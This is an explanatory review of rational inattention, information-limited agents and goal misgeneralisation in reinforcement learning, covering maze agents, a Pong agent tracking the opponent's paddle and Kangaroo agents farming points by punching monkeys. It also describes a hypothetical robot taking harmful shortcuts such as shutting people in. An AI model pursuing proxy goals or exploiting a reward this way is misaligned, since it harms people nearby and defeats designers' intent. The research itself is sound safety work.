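Standard economic data record which options people had and which they chose. Caplin's review starts from a warning that Henry Block and Jacob Marschak gave about such data in 1960. Someone who sometimes picks one option and sometimes another may have trouble telling the two apart, or may see the difference clearly and like them about equally. Block and Marschak called the two causes "perceptibility" and "desirability", and argued that predicting behaviour may require separating them, because one can change while the other stays the same.

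The traveller who pays 0.5 per nat takes each bus on about half the days, and so does a traveller who knows which bus is fast but doesn't care. A record of their choices alone would not distinguish them, but a record that also showed which bus was fast each day would. The first traveller takes the red bus on 88% of the days when it is fast and 12% of the days when it is slow, while the indifferent traveller takes it half the time in both cases.

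Economists use the term "state-dependent stochastic choice data" for the probability of each choice in each state of the world. Caplin notes that psychologists have collected such data since 1834, when Ernst Weber put a weight in each of a person's hands, chose at random which hand got the heavier one, and asked which felt heavier. Economists took much longer to adopt the method.

An observer can use the data to check whether a given utility function can explain the choices. On the days when the first traveller takes the red bus, it is fast 88% of the time, so the bus is worth 0.88 on average and was a better choice than the train. If the figure were 60%, the train would have been better, and either the utility function or the assumption of good decisions would be wrong. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, developed a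 test for whether someone is acquiring costly information optimally. They also found limits to how precisely an observer can recover the costs of attention from choices.

However, such data may not settle the matter if the agent always does the same thing. The traveller who pays 1 per nat takes the train whichever bus is fast. That is sensible for someone who has no idea which bus is fast, but also for someone who knows and still prefers the train, or someone who has a rough idea and dislikes risk. An observer would have to change the situation to tell them apart. Announcing which bus is fast would make everyone except the train lover switch to it, because the announcement removes both ignorance and risk. A free report that is right 88% of the time would be more useful, because the original traveller will follow it while a sufficiently cautious one will stay on the train.

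Mistaking the effects of costly information for a preference can have serious consequences. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an employer who decides whether to hire applicants after studying their applications. If the employer expects applicants from some group to be much worse than the alternative, reading their applications isn't worth the effort, and the employer rejects them all. An observer might attribute this to dislike of the group. The applicants are turned away in either case, but the remedy may depend on the cause. Similarly, *Attentional Complements* shows that scarce attention can make substitutes look like complements, which are goods that people want together.

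### Laboratory tests

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the theory on students in four experiments. In each round, a student saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose between bets whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit and no charge for looking, so getting information took only time and effort. Anyone willing to count could get the right answer, and a few students did.

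In the first experiment, there were either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. Option a paid 50 points in both cases. Option b paid 30 or 40 points if there were 49 red balls and 52 or 55 if there were 51, depending on the treatment. The points were chances of winning a $20 prize, so expected-utility theory predicts that attitudes to risk will not affect the choice. With only these two options, students had little reason to count. Dean and Neligh then added option c, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made counting worthwhile, and a student who counted 51 would want option b.

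In rounds with 51 red balls, the 28 students chose b 28% of the time when only a and b were available and 56% of the time after c was added. Random changes of taste could not produce this increase, because a new option could only draw choices away from the existing ones. A fixed filter, such as poor eyesight, could not produce it for the same reason, so the students must have changed how much they looked.

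The second experiment varied the reward for the right answer from 5 points to 95. The average accuracy of the 52 students rose from 67% to 75%, which is evidence against a fixed capacity, since someone already using all of their capacity could not improve. For 81% of the students, behaviour was consistent with some cost of information, but behaviour was much less consistent with a cost proportional to mutual information. An accuracy of 67% means odds of about 2 to 1 of being right. If the cost were proportional, a reward 19 times as large should raise those odds to the 19th power, or more than 500,000 to 1, but they rose only to 3 to 1.

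Averaging over students with different information costs might account for some of this discrepancy, so Dean and Neligh also compared each student's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, the student's accuracy rose significantly less than the theory predicted, and in 8 it rose significantly more.

The third experiment is the most relevant to consideration sets. The 54 students had to judge whether there were 47 or 53 red balls, for a prize of $10. At first the two numbers were equally likely, and a student might have been right 70% of the time. If the experimenters then announce that 47 has a 75% probability, the mutual-information theory predicts that this student will stop looking and always bet on 47, because that is more reliable than the student's own judgement was. The bet on 53 should therefore leave the consideration set.

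Dean and Neligh used each student's accuracy in the equal-odds rounds to predict who would give up the less likely bet when the probability of the more likely one was 60%, 75% or 85%. Of the students predicted to give it up, 27% to 35% did so completely. Of those predicted to keep using it, 0% to 13% gave it up. The theory therefore identifies the conditions that make people drop an option, but most people in those conditions still choose it occasionally.

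In the fourth experiment, 23 students had to say whether the number of red balls was in the lower or upper half of a range, such as 41 to 60. Their accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from the middle. A cost based on mutual information predicts that they would be as likely to make a mistake with 60 balls as with 51, because it depends only on the payoffs, which were the same for every number in the same half. It does not account for some things looking more alike than others.

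The journal version, Dean and Neligh (2023), *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, reaches the same conclusions. A more general information cost, which lets attention respond more flexibly to rewards and makes some states harder to tell apart than others, fits the data best. *An Optimizing Neuroeconomic Model of Discrete Choice* also finds that a model with more limits on how people process information explains their choices and reaction times better than rational inattention does.

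Maćkowiak and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the task. The theory assumes that an agent can get exactly the information it wants, which a student looking at a screen of balls cannot do. Mutual information would be a more plausible cost if the student could ask someone which colour was more common. The designer of a computer program can choose the cost function, and adding a penalty on mutual information to the program's objective should produce the abrupt exclusions of the bus example, provided that the program maximises that objective.

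### When a designer chooses the filter

So far, the agent has chosen its information or taken whatever was available. A designer may instead choose what the agent learns to influence what it does. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied this problem in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Caplin notes that they describe information as rational inattention theory does, as a set of beliefs the agent might end up with and a probability for each. Here, though, the designer picks the set, and the designer's aims differ from the agent's.

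Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and both of them know this. The judge would acquit all 100 if there were no investigation, and would convict the 30 guilty defendants if the investigation were perfect.

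The prosecutor can do better by designing a deliberately imperfect investigation. It reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and "innocent" for the other 40. A defendant with a "guilty" report is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge convicts twice as many people as are guilty, despite knowing how the investigation works and correctly inferring the probability of guilt from each report.

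The judge gains nothing from the investigation. With it, the judge reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants, the 30 who are guilty and the 40 whom the investigation clears, but acquitting everyone would also have been right 70 times. The reports contain 0.28 bits of information about each defendant's guilt, but only the prosecutor benefits from them.

The prosecutor cannot get more than 60 convictions in 100 cases, because the judge knows how the investigation produces its reports. Averaged over all the reports, the judge's belief in guilt must equal the initial 30%. If some reports raise the belief to the 50% needed for conviction, others must lower it, and the prosecutor does best when those lower it to zero. The belief can then reach 50% for at most 60 defendants in 100. A stricter judge leaves less room for manipulation. If conviction required 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get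 at most 33 convictions in 100, barely more than the 30 from a perfect investigation.

The same reasoning applies to the traveller when information is free to use but a designer controls all of it. Suppose the train is worth 0.7. Without information the traveller takes the train, so a designer who wants that can withhold everything, but one who wants the traveller to take the red bus has to provide some information. Of the filters that the traveller understands, the best for this second designer reports "red" whenever the red bus is fast and also on three sevenths of the days when it is slow. After that report, the red bus is fast with a probability of exactly 70%, which just matches the train. If the traveller settles the tie in the designer's favour, they take the red bus on 71% of days, although it is fast on only half of all days. On the remaining days, the traveller can tell that the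 blue bus is fast and takes it.

These results hold only if the designer commits to the filter in advance. A prosecutor who could change a report after seeing the evidence would always write "guilty", and the judge would learn to ignore the reports. A designer can commit more easily by writing the filter as a fixed program and letting the agent inspect it.

The limit also disappears if the agent doesn't know about the filter. A traveller who believed every report would take the red bus every day if every report was "red", at least until they noticed that the bus was slow half the time. Some agents fall in between, knowing that someone may be withholding information but not allowing for it enough. Caplin describes experiments by Jin and colleagues in which one person could disclose a fact to another or withhold it. The receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, and the senders sometimes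 exploited this by hiding the truth.

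## How limited information changes intermediate goals in longer tasks

Unlike the traveller choosing between two buses and a train, who had one decision to make, a robot crossing a building has to decide at every junction, and the right decision depends on where it is. It can use less information by taking a route where most decisions are easy, even if that route is longer. It may then head for places that are useful only because they simplify the rest of the journey.

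### The price of a route

In *A space of goals* (2021), Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues studied this trade-off with simulated agents on square grids. The agent loses one point for every move until it reaches its goal, so it would take a shortest path if there were no penalty for using information. Archer and colleagues added such a penalty for decisions that depend on the agent's position.

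Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent makes move a in square s. Let p̂(a) be the probability of the same move averaged over all the squares that the agent passes through on its way to the goal, from every possible start. The information used by one move is log(π(a|s)/p̂(a)). This is zero if the agent would be just as likely to make that move anywhere, and large if the move is unusual for it. I(s) is the expected total for a journey that starts in square s, and N(s) is the expected number of moves. The agent minimises what physicists would call a free energy,

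F(s) = N(s) + I(s)/β,

where 1/β is the price, in moves, of one unit of information. A high β therefore means that information is cheap.

Suppose a direct route takes six moves and five units of information, while a detour along a wall takes eight moves and one unit. The agent chooses the route with the lower total of moves plus information divided by β. At β = 10 the total is 6.5 for the direct route and 8.1 for the detour, so the agent goes direct. At β = 1 the totals are 11 and 9, so it takes the detour. The choice switches at β = 2, where a unit of information counts as half a move.

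The best policy depends on the agent's average behaviour, which in turn depends on the policy, so a computer has to find the two together. Archer and colleagues use a version of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, a method from the theory of data compression. It starts with an agent that moves at random and then alternates between two steps. The first step works out how often the agent would occupy each square before reaching the goal, and averages the policy over those squares to get p̂. The second step holds p̂ fixed and improves the policy. For each move it computes C(s,a), which is one plus the free energy of the square where the move leads, and then sets

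π(a|s) = p̂(a)·exp(−β·C(s,a)) / Σ_b p̂(b)·exp(−β·C(s,b)).

This has the same form as the rule for a single choice, except that the cost of a move includes everything that follows it. The computer updates the free energy of each square at the same time, and stops when further rounds make almost no difference. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, explain why the average is the right standard of comparison. For a single decision, using the average as the default behaviour gives the lowest information cost, which then equals the mutual information between the state and the action.

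In a five-by-five grid, an agent that can move up, down, left or right needs four moves to get from the centre to a corner. With almost no penalty on using information (β = 100), Archer and colleagues find that this trip uses 1.42 bits, while the trip back uses 5.42.

The difference arises because an agent heading for the bottom right corner only moves down or right. Either direction works away from the edges, so the agent can pick one at random and use no information. Once it reaches an edge, only one of the two is useful, and each further move takes one bit. Picking at random would use 1.5 bits on average, but the agent uses slightly less by staying near the diagonal, so that it reaches an edge later. An agent heading for the centre may need any of the four directions, depending on where it starts, so each of its four moves takes one bit more.

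Moves against the usual direction of travel use the most information. If the goal lies halfway between the centre and the bottom right corner, a last move down into it uses 1.35 bits and a last move up into it uses 3.22 bits, because few journeys to that goal involve moving up.

Archer and colleagues also mapped a larger grid, eleven squares by eleven, using the free energy of travelling between two squares as the distance between them. At β = 100 the map looks like the original grid. As β falls and using information is penalised more heavily, the corners move closer together. At β = 0.1 the grid looks as if it were wrapped round a ball, although the number of moves between the corners hasn't changed. The corners draw together because an agent that hits a wall loses one move and stays where it is. It can therefore reach a corner by moving in roughly the right direction without checking its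 position, but it would overshoot a goal in the middle if it did the same.

### Way-points

Hill walkers use the same method in fog. They aim well to the east of a hut, because they might miss it if they walked straight towards it. When they meet a fence, they follow it west to the hut. The point where they meet the fence is an intermediate goal. It lies off the shortest route, but it lets them find the hut without knowing exactly where they are.

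Similar way-points appear in a seven-by-seven grid where the agent can also move diagonally. In one example from Archer and colleagues, the goal is three moves from the start. At β = 0.07, going to a corner first and then out along the diagonal lowers the free energy by about 19%, although the detour takes at least seven moves. They also counted how often each square served as a way-point with little or no increase in free energy. Corners did so most often, followed by squares on the edges and diagonals.

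The most extreme case is a one-square journey from a corner to the square beside it. At β = 0.01, information use is penalised so heavily that the agent behaves almost identically in every square, and in the corner it tends to move into the walls. It has a 1.6% chance of leaving on each move, so it stays for about 60 moves on average. If the agent first aims for the square diagonally next to the corner and then for the goal, the free energy falls from 73.9 to 10.9.

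These savings are probably overstated. An agent with a way-point follows one policy before it and another after it, so it must remember which one applies. Archer and colleagues leave this memory out of their calculation, and say that a complete account would have to include it. They also prove that splitting a journey cannot lower the free energy if the way-point is the only square the two legs share. The savings therefore depend on the agent behaving differently in the same square at different times, which requires the memory that the calculation omits.

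Gottwald and Braun do account for the information needed to choose between parts of a task. In their model, some units make decisions and others select the default behaviour those units start from, and every unit has its own limit on information. Across a wide range of tasks and limits, they find that specialised units under a coordinator generally do better than other arrangements. Dividing up a task can therefore be worthwhile even when choosing between the parts uses limited information, although their result is about several units with separate limits, not one traveller.

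A less dramatic example from the seven-by-seven grid avoids the difficulty. At β = 100, an agent travelling from one corner to the next could follow the edge and arrive in six moves, but most simulated journeys pass through the square diagonally next to the goal, which also takes six moves. The agent doesn't need a second policy to do this, because a small penalty on information is enough to make it prefer one of several equally short routes.

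Way-points can also arise from what an agent has to know about its goal, rather than its position. Sander van Dijk and Daniel Polani called the amount of information an agent needs about its goal relevant goal information, and *First-Person Perceptual Guidance Behavior Decomposition using Active Constraint Classification* (2017) mentions it as one basis for identifying sub-goals. Suppose the warehouse robot is in a storeroom with one door, and its parcel must go to one of four bays outside, each in a different direction from the door. Inside the storeroom, the best move is the same for all four bays, so the robot doesn't need to know which bay it is serving. At the door, it needs two bits of information to choose among them. The doorway is a natural sub-goal because the information required changes there, and a robot with little memory could wait until it reached the door to read the delivery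 label.

The doorway lies on every route out of the storeroom, so treating it as a sub-goal doesn't lengthen the journey. Hardly any shortest routes pass through the corners of the open grid, and the agent goes there only because its information is tightly limited. In both cases, each move still loses the agent one point and the final goal stays the same. If the limit is loosened, the agent no longer has a reason to visit the corners, but it will still go through the doorway.

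### Policy compression in people

Psychologists use the same trade-off to model human behaviour. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys this work, including studies by Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman, who call the idea policy compression. As in Sims's version of rational inattention, the number of bits has a fixed limit. People earn as much reward as they can within that limit by responding in the same way to situations that call for different actions.

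Suppose a worker sorts parcels into two bays, earning one point for each correct placement, and 80% of the parcels belong in the left bay. Sorting perfectly would take 0.72 bits of information per parcel. If each bit used deducts about 0.32 points, the best policy uses only 0.25 bits per parcel and places 90% of the parcels correctly. The worker correctly places 98% of the left-bay parcels but only 56% of the right-bay parcels, although both kinds earn the same number of points.

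Some evidence suggests that people simplify their plans. Archer and colleagues cite an experiment by Mark Ho and others in which people used a simplified mental picture of a grid with obstacles to plan their way through it. This fits the general idea of compression, but it does not show that people's costs are proportional to mutual information. In Dean and Neligh's experiments with coloured balls, a cost of that form predicted people's choices poorly.

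### Choosing what to learn

The agents in the grids have a complete map and limit how much they use it. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings must also decide how much to learn about them. The standard test case is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms, each with an unknown average payout, and learns about an arm only by trying it.

A common method, Thompson sampling, draws one possible set of payouts at random from the agent's current beliefs and chooses the arm that would be best if those payouts were correct. The agent therefore picks each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being the best. This works well with a few arms, but with many, the agent keeps trying new ones even after it has found some that are nearly as good as the best.

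Arumugam and Van Roy give the agent a less demanding aim. Let E be the unknown environment, A* the best action in it, and r(a) the average reward of action a. The agent computes a target action Ã, which may depend on the environment, by minimising

I(E;Ã) + β·E[(r(A*) − r(Ã))²].

The first term is how much information about the environment the agent would need to identify the target. The second is β times the expected squared shortfall from the best action. The designer sets β, and the agent works out the target.

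The computation again alternates between two steps. It begins with every action equally likely in every possible environment e. The first step averages the target's probabilities over the agent's current beliefs, q(a) = E[p(a|E)]. The second step updates the probabilities for each environment,

p(a|e) ∝ q(a)·exp(−β·d(a,e)),

where d(a,e) is the squared shortfall of action a in environment e. After enough rounds, the agent draws one environment from its beliefs, picks an action from p(a|e) and observes the reward. It then updates its beliefs and computes a new target, so the target changes as the agent learns.

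As β grows, all the probability moves to the best action in each environment and the method becomes Thompson sampling. As β approaches zero, the exponential approaches 1, the probabilities keep their starting values, and the agent chooses at random.

In the first simulation in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023), an agent believes that three arms have average rewards of about −1, 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The agent maximises expected reward minus a penalty of λ per nat of information. When λ is below 0.1, it behaves like Thompson sampling. As λ rises from 0.1 to 10, it stops choosing the worst arm and then the middle one, until it always picks the third. Above 10, its choices become more random again.

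Random choice, the last result, cannot be the best solution to the stated problem, because always picking the third arm also uses no information about the environment and earns 1 on average, while random choice earns 0. The algorithm probably stops before reaching the optimum because it starts from random choice and moves away from it very slowly when λ is large. An agent that optimised perfectly would settle on the arm it already believed to be best and never investigate the others.

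In a second simulation with ten arms, all agents with β of 100 or less kept losing reward at a steady rate, so they never settled on the best arm. At β = 100, falling 0.1 short of the best arm's reward counts as much as one bit of information. If the average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten arms beats the second best by about 0.09 on average. That gap is worth only 0.8 bits, so the agent often has little reason to tell the two arms apart.

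With somewhat higher values of β, the agent found the best arm faster than Thompson sampling did. Arumugam and Van Roy had seen the same in their own experiments. This can happen when the shortfall the agent tolerates is smaller than the gap between the best arm and the second-best arm. Only the best arm is then good enough, but the agent spends less effort on details that do not help identify it.

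Arumugam and colleagues also compared the method with an older one in which the designer sets a fixed tolerance and the agent accepts the first action within it. In simulations with 1,000 arms, the computed targets required less information for the same shortfall. They prove a limit on the total reward that an agent can expect to lose while learning:

expected loss ≤ √(K·T·R/2) + T·√D,

where K is the number of arms, T the number of rounds, R the information needed for the target in nats, and D the squared shortfall that the agent accepts. Rewards average between 0 and 1. With ten arms, an agent that insists on the best one has D = 0 and needs at most 2.3 nats, so it can expect to lose no more than 34 points in 100 rounds or 339 in 10,000. Accepting a shortfall of 0.1 reduces the first term but adds 10 points to the limit over 100 rounds and 1,000 over 10,000. An easier target is therefore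 most useful when time is short.

In these bandits, an action affects only the next reward. For tasks with several steps, the review describes agents that aim to learn a simplified model of the world. The designer specifies which errors in the model matter, such as errors in predicting a plan's reward, and the agent can ignore everything else. A robot could then learn to push a trolley without fully learning the laws of motion. The evidence for this version consists of theorems, which assume that the agent can work out the best plan for any model, however much computation that takes.

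The action or model that the agent tries to identify changes, but the reward function does not. However, squaring the shortfall introduces a kind of caution that is not in the reward function. Suppose one action always falls 0.2 short of the best, while another is usually the best but falls 1 point short one time in ten. The second loses only 0.1 on average, so an agent maximising expected reward would choose it. But its average squared shortfall is 0.1, compared with 0.04 for the first, so an agent that could not find out more would target the first.

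The effects of a learning target can also outlast the limit that caused them. If the limit were removed, the worker sorting parcels would immediately get every parcel right, because the labels show where they belong. But an agent that had stopped exploring would have no data on the arms it had never tried, so it would have to start exploring again before its behaviour could improve.

### Whether settling for less makes an agent safer

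In these models, whether a result is "good enough" depends only on reward, so an agent that accepts such a result is not necessarily safer than one that insists on the best. Suppose a robot earns reward only for speed, and can deliver a parcel in 2 minutes by going around a workshop or in 1.9 minutes by driving through it, where people are working. A robot that tolerates a loss of 0.2 minutes will accept either route and choose the one that requires less information. If a painted line on the floor leads through the workshop, the robot will probably follow it.

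How an agent treats the grid's walls also depends on its objective. When a collision wastes only one move, an agent short of information uses the walls as guides and keeps bumping into them. Archer and colleagues expect that if collisions carried a large penalty, the agent would instead keep away from walls and corners, especially when information was scarce, because its movements would be too erratic to risk going near them. A shortage of information can therefore make an agent keep well away from a danger, but only if its objective already penalizes that danger.

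If the reward ignores the people in the workshop, the robot also has no reason to use its limited information to find out where they are standing. As the limit on information tightens, the robot may come to prefer blunt actions, such as closing every door in the building instead of checking which ones it was told to close, even if that shuts people in.

Less exploration is a more plausible safety benefit. In the ten-armed simulations of Arumugam and colleagues, agents with lower values of β had less to learn at the start and ran out of things to learn sooner. If trying unfamiliar actions can do damage, an agent that stops experimenting early will do less damage. But it may stop before discovering that the action it has settled on is harmful, or that a safer one would have earned just as much reward.

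## How the inputs given in training shape the goal an agent learns

In the models of bus travellers and grid walkers, the agent has its goal from the start, and limiting its information only changes how it pursues that goal. Training, by contrast, adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more reward without specifying what the behaviour is for. A warehouse robot that never saw aisle 4 in training could therefore have learned to fetch parcels only from the aisles in view.

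Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. When two goals earn the same reward in training, the agent's inputs help determine which one it learns, because some features of what it sees are easier to learn from than others.

### Which features an agent learns to pursue

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training inputs shape the goals of simulated agents in small mazes. Each agent is a neural network that receives an image of the maze and chooses moves. It earns one point for reaching a goal object and loses a tenth of a point for every other move. The goal object stays the same throughout a stage of training. If it is a red cross, the agent could learn to seek red things, crosses, only red crosses, or any object, since all earn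 the same reward.

The first analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve were each trained on one object, drawn from three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young then made copies of these twelve and trained each copy on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that had never appeared in training. For each pair they ran 100 mazes and recorded which object, if either, the agent reached first.

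Training did not require agents to choose consistently between two objects, but most did. Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess player's rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often 89.7% of the time. This average covers a larger group of 298 agents, including some that trained with a worthless second object in the maze.

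Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did, though the effect depended on the shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had less influence than any other feature.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises both, at rates that differ from feature to feature. With the rates they estimate, an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on red crosses attaches about 67% of the object's value to its shape. If it trains on red diamonds instead, the figure is only 44%. The rule for giving rewards was the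 same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the objects look and from the kind of network that processes the images. These were convolutional networks, which earlier work had found to favour shape over colour. Another design might favour something else.

Early preferences also lasted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature earned it any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained only on red crosses. After the first stage, the agent was already heading for red objects, so it could earn the reward without learning much about their shape.

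Hiding a misleading feature partway through training may therefore leave the agent's preference for it intact, even though the agent can't act on the feature while it is hidden. The evidence comes from one type of network in simple mazes, with one training run per agent. The order of the two training stages also mattered less than these examples suggest. A version of the model that left out the order predicted preferences almost as well as the full model, while a version that used only the last stage did clearly worse.

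### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Brown and Young changed which object earned the reward and let their agents see everything. An earlier paper, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024), gives the clearest case of changing the inputs themselves. It studies agents that play Atari video games, including Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball.

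The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle to follow the ball's height with a slight delay, so the two heights are more than 99% correlated. An agent can therefore place its own paddle by watching the opponent's. The opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

Delfosse and colleagues used concept bottlenecks to discover the problem. A concept bottleneck makes a network describe its input as a list of quantities that people can understand, then decide from that list alone. Here the list contains the positions, sizes and colours of the objects on the screen, and relations such as distance and speed. A human-readable decision tree then picks the action. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This had not been apparent in ordinary agents, which play directly from the pixels, because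 maps of the image regions that affected their choices highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a sensible player.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, and both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. When the researchers instead removed the opponent from the list of objects before training, the resulting agents could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent.

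This fixed filter improved performance, though an ideal agent could never expect to gain from losing free information. An ideal agent would use the opponent's paddle when it was visible and the ball when it was not. The trained agents had learned to use only the paddle, and the filter made them learn to use the ball, which still worked when the paddle was hidden. The concept bottleneck did not achieve this by itself, since agents with the complete list of concepts failed just as the ordinary ones did. A person had to read the tree, notice the mistake and decide what to remove.

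The Pong failure, which Delfosse and colleagues call a misaligned goal, could also be the result of a misleading cue. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of a wrong goal. A simulated mouse earns a reward for finding cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner of the maze. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner will find its way there through an unfamiliar maze and ignore cheese elsewhere. The Pong agents don't pursue a different goal in this way when their opponent is invisible. They play as if they are still trying to hit the ball but have lost their only evidence of where it is.

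Delfosse and colleagues also tested a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This doesn't show which goal the agent learned either. An agent whose goal was to keep the two paddles level would line up with the motionless paddle, and so would an agent that was trying to meet the ball and used the paddle to judge its height. If an agent just turns each image into a movement, there may be no fact about which description is correct. The distinction matters more for an agent that plans, because telling it where the ball is would correct its mistake if it was trying to meet the ball, but would change nothing if its only goal was to keep the paddles level. Removing the opponent from the inputs before training prevents the agent from learning either to match the opponent's paddle or to use it as a cue.

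In Kangaroo, another of the games, the problem was the reward rather than the inputs. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. Punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue, so agents pursued the objective they had been given and learned to stay at the bottom and punch. Hiding the monkeys might have made them harder to hit, but it would not have made the rescue worth more. Delfosse and colleagues instead added a reward based on the distance to the joey, and the agents then completed the level.

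Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, followed this up by testing people and agents on easier versions of Atari games. In one, the player has to cross a road where all the cars have stopped. People who had practised the original games improved on 13 of 15 easier versions, while most agents did much worse on most of them. Agents with concept bottlenecks lost the least performance, about 20% overall. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that received lists of objects, but these agents still failed after many changes to the gameplay. Describing the screen in terms of objects therefore removes some misleading cues but leaves others, such as an opponent's position.

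### When extra input makes an imitator worse

A similar problem can arise when an agent learns by copying a person, without any reward. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called it causal confusion in a 2019 paper on imitation learning. Brown and Young cite the paper as an example of how trained models exploit shortcuts.

Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a human driver, and its images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly and is far easier to detect than a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, so the program may learn to brake when the light is on. But once the program is driving, the light comes on only after the program has braked, so the program may never brake. If someone covers the dashboard before training, the program has to learn when to brake from what it sees on the road, and it drives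 better even though it receives less input.

Good's theorem about free information does not rule this out, because it applies only to an agent that draws the right conclusion from each observation. The imitator learned what the light meant when someone else was driving, and the light means something different when the imitator drives.

### The information bottleneck method

In both Pong and the driving example, a person has to know what to hide. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced a method around 2000 that makes the selection automatically, called the information bottleneck. It puts an information cost inside the network. The network first turns its input X into an internal summary Z, and then uses only Z to predict a target Y, such as the correct action. In the form given by *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), training minimises

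E[−log p(Y|Z)] + β·I(X;Z).

The first term is the prediction error, which is small when the network assigns a high probability to the correct target. The second is a penalty, the mutual information between the input and the summary multiplied by a weight β. A detail is worth keeping only if it reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty. For example, a reading from the warehouse sensor that is right 90% of the time takes one bit to store and removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the aisle, so storing it is better than discarding it only if β is below 0.53. The colour of the shelves is unrelated to whether the aisle is blocked, so the network does best to discard it whenever β is positive.

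The mutual information is hard to calculate, because it depends on how the summaries are distributed across all possible inputs. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which adds the method to concept bottlenecks, credits Alemi and colleagues with a practical version from 2017. The network produces a probability distribution over summaries, p(z|x), usually a bell curve with a certain centre and width. The penalty then becomes

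β·E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z))],

where q is a reference distribution, often a standard bell curve, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. To record something about its input, the network has to move the curve away from the reference or change its width, and either one increases the penalty.

This version is called variational because it replaces the mutual information, I(X;Z), with an upper bound that is easier to compute. That bound is the expected divergence, which equals I(X;Z) plus the divergence between the actual average distribution of summaries and q. A divergence is never negative, so the expected divergence is at least as large as I(X;Z). A network that keeps the penalty low must therefore keep little information about the input in its summary.

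### Adding a bottleneck to a policy

Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, applied the idea to an agent that receives a different goal in each episode, such as the location of a reward. The agent maximises

E[r] − β·I(A;G|S),

where r is the reward, A the action, G the goal and S the current state. The cost applies to how much the agent's actions depend on its goal. Looking at its surroundings is free.

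In a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at each end of the bar, the agent should do the same thing on the way up the stem whichever goal it has, so it incurs no penalty there. At the junction, it needs one bit of information about its goal to choose between left and right. The penalty therefore encourages the agent to form habits that serve many goals and to consult its goal only where the goal makes a difference. The same kind of information makes a storeroom door a natural sub-goal for a delivery robot.

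Goyal and colleagues trained agents on mazes with two rooms and tested them on mazes with ten small ones. The agent with the penalty solved nearly all of the larger mazes, while an ordinary agent solved fewer than half. This is a gain in competence, but both agents received their goal explicitly, so the result provides little evidence about which goal an agent will learn when it has to infer one from rewards.

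In a second set of experiments, Goyal and colleagues turned the penalty into a reward. They froze the trained network's encoder, the part that produces the summaries, and gave new agents a bonus for reaching places where it used a lot of information about the goal. Junctions, which had been useful on the way to something else, now earned a reward themselves. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so the agent does not keep collecting it forever, but until it fades, the new agent has a different objective.

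Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, found that an information bottleneck helps agents avoid overfitting to the levels they trained on. One of their tests used CoinRun, a platform game. Lauro Langosco and others later used a modified version of CoinRun to study goal misgeneralisation. An obvious next experiment would be to train agents on the modified game with and without a bottleneck and see which goal they pursue. Such tests still seem scarce at the end of 2026. Most studies of bottlenecks report scores in unfamiliar levels, and a low score may mean either that an agent is incompetent or that it is competently pursuing a different goal.

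### Adding a bottleneck to a reward model

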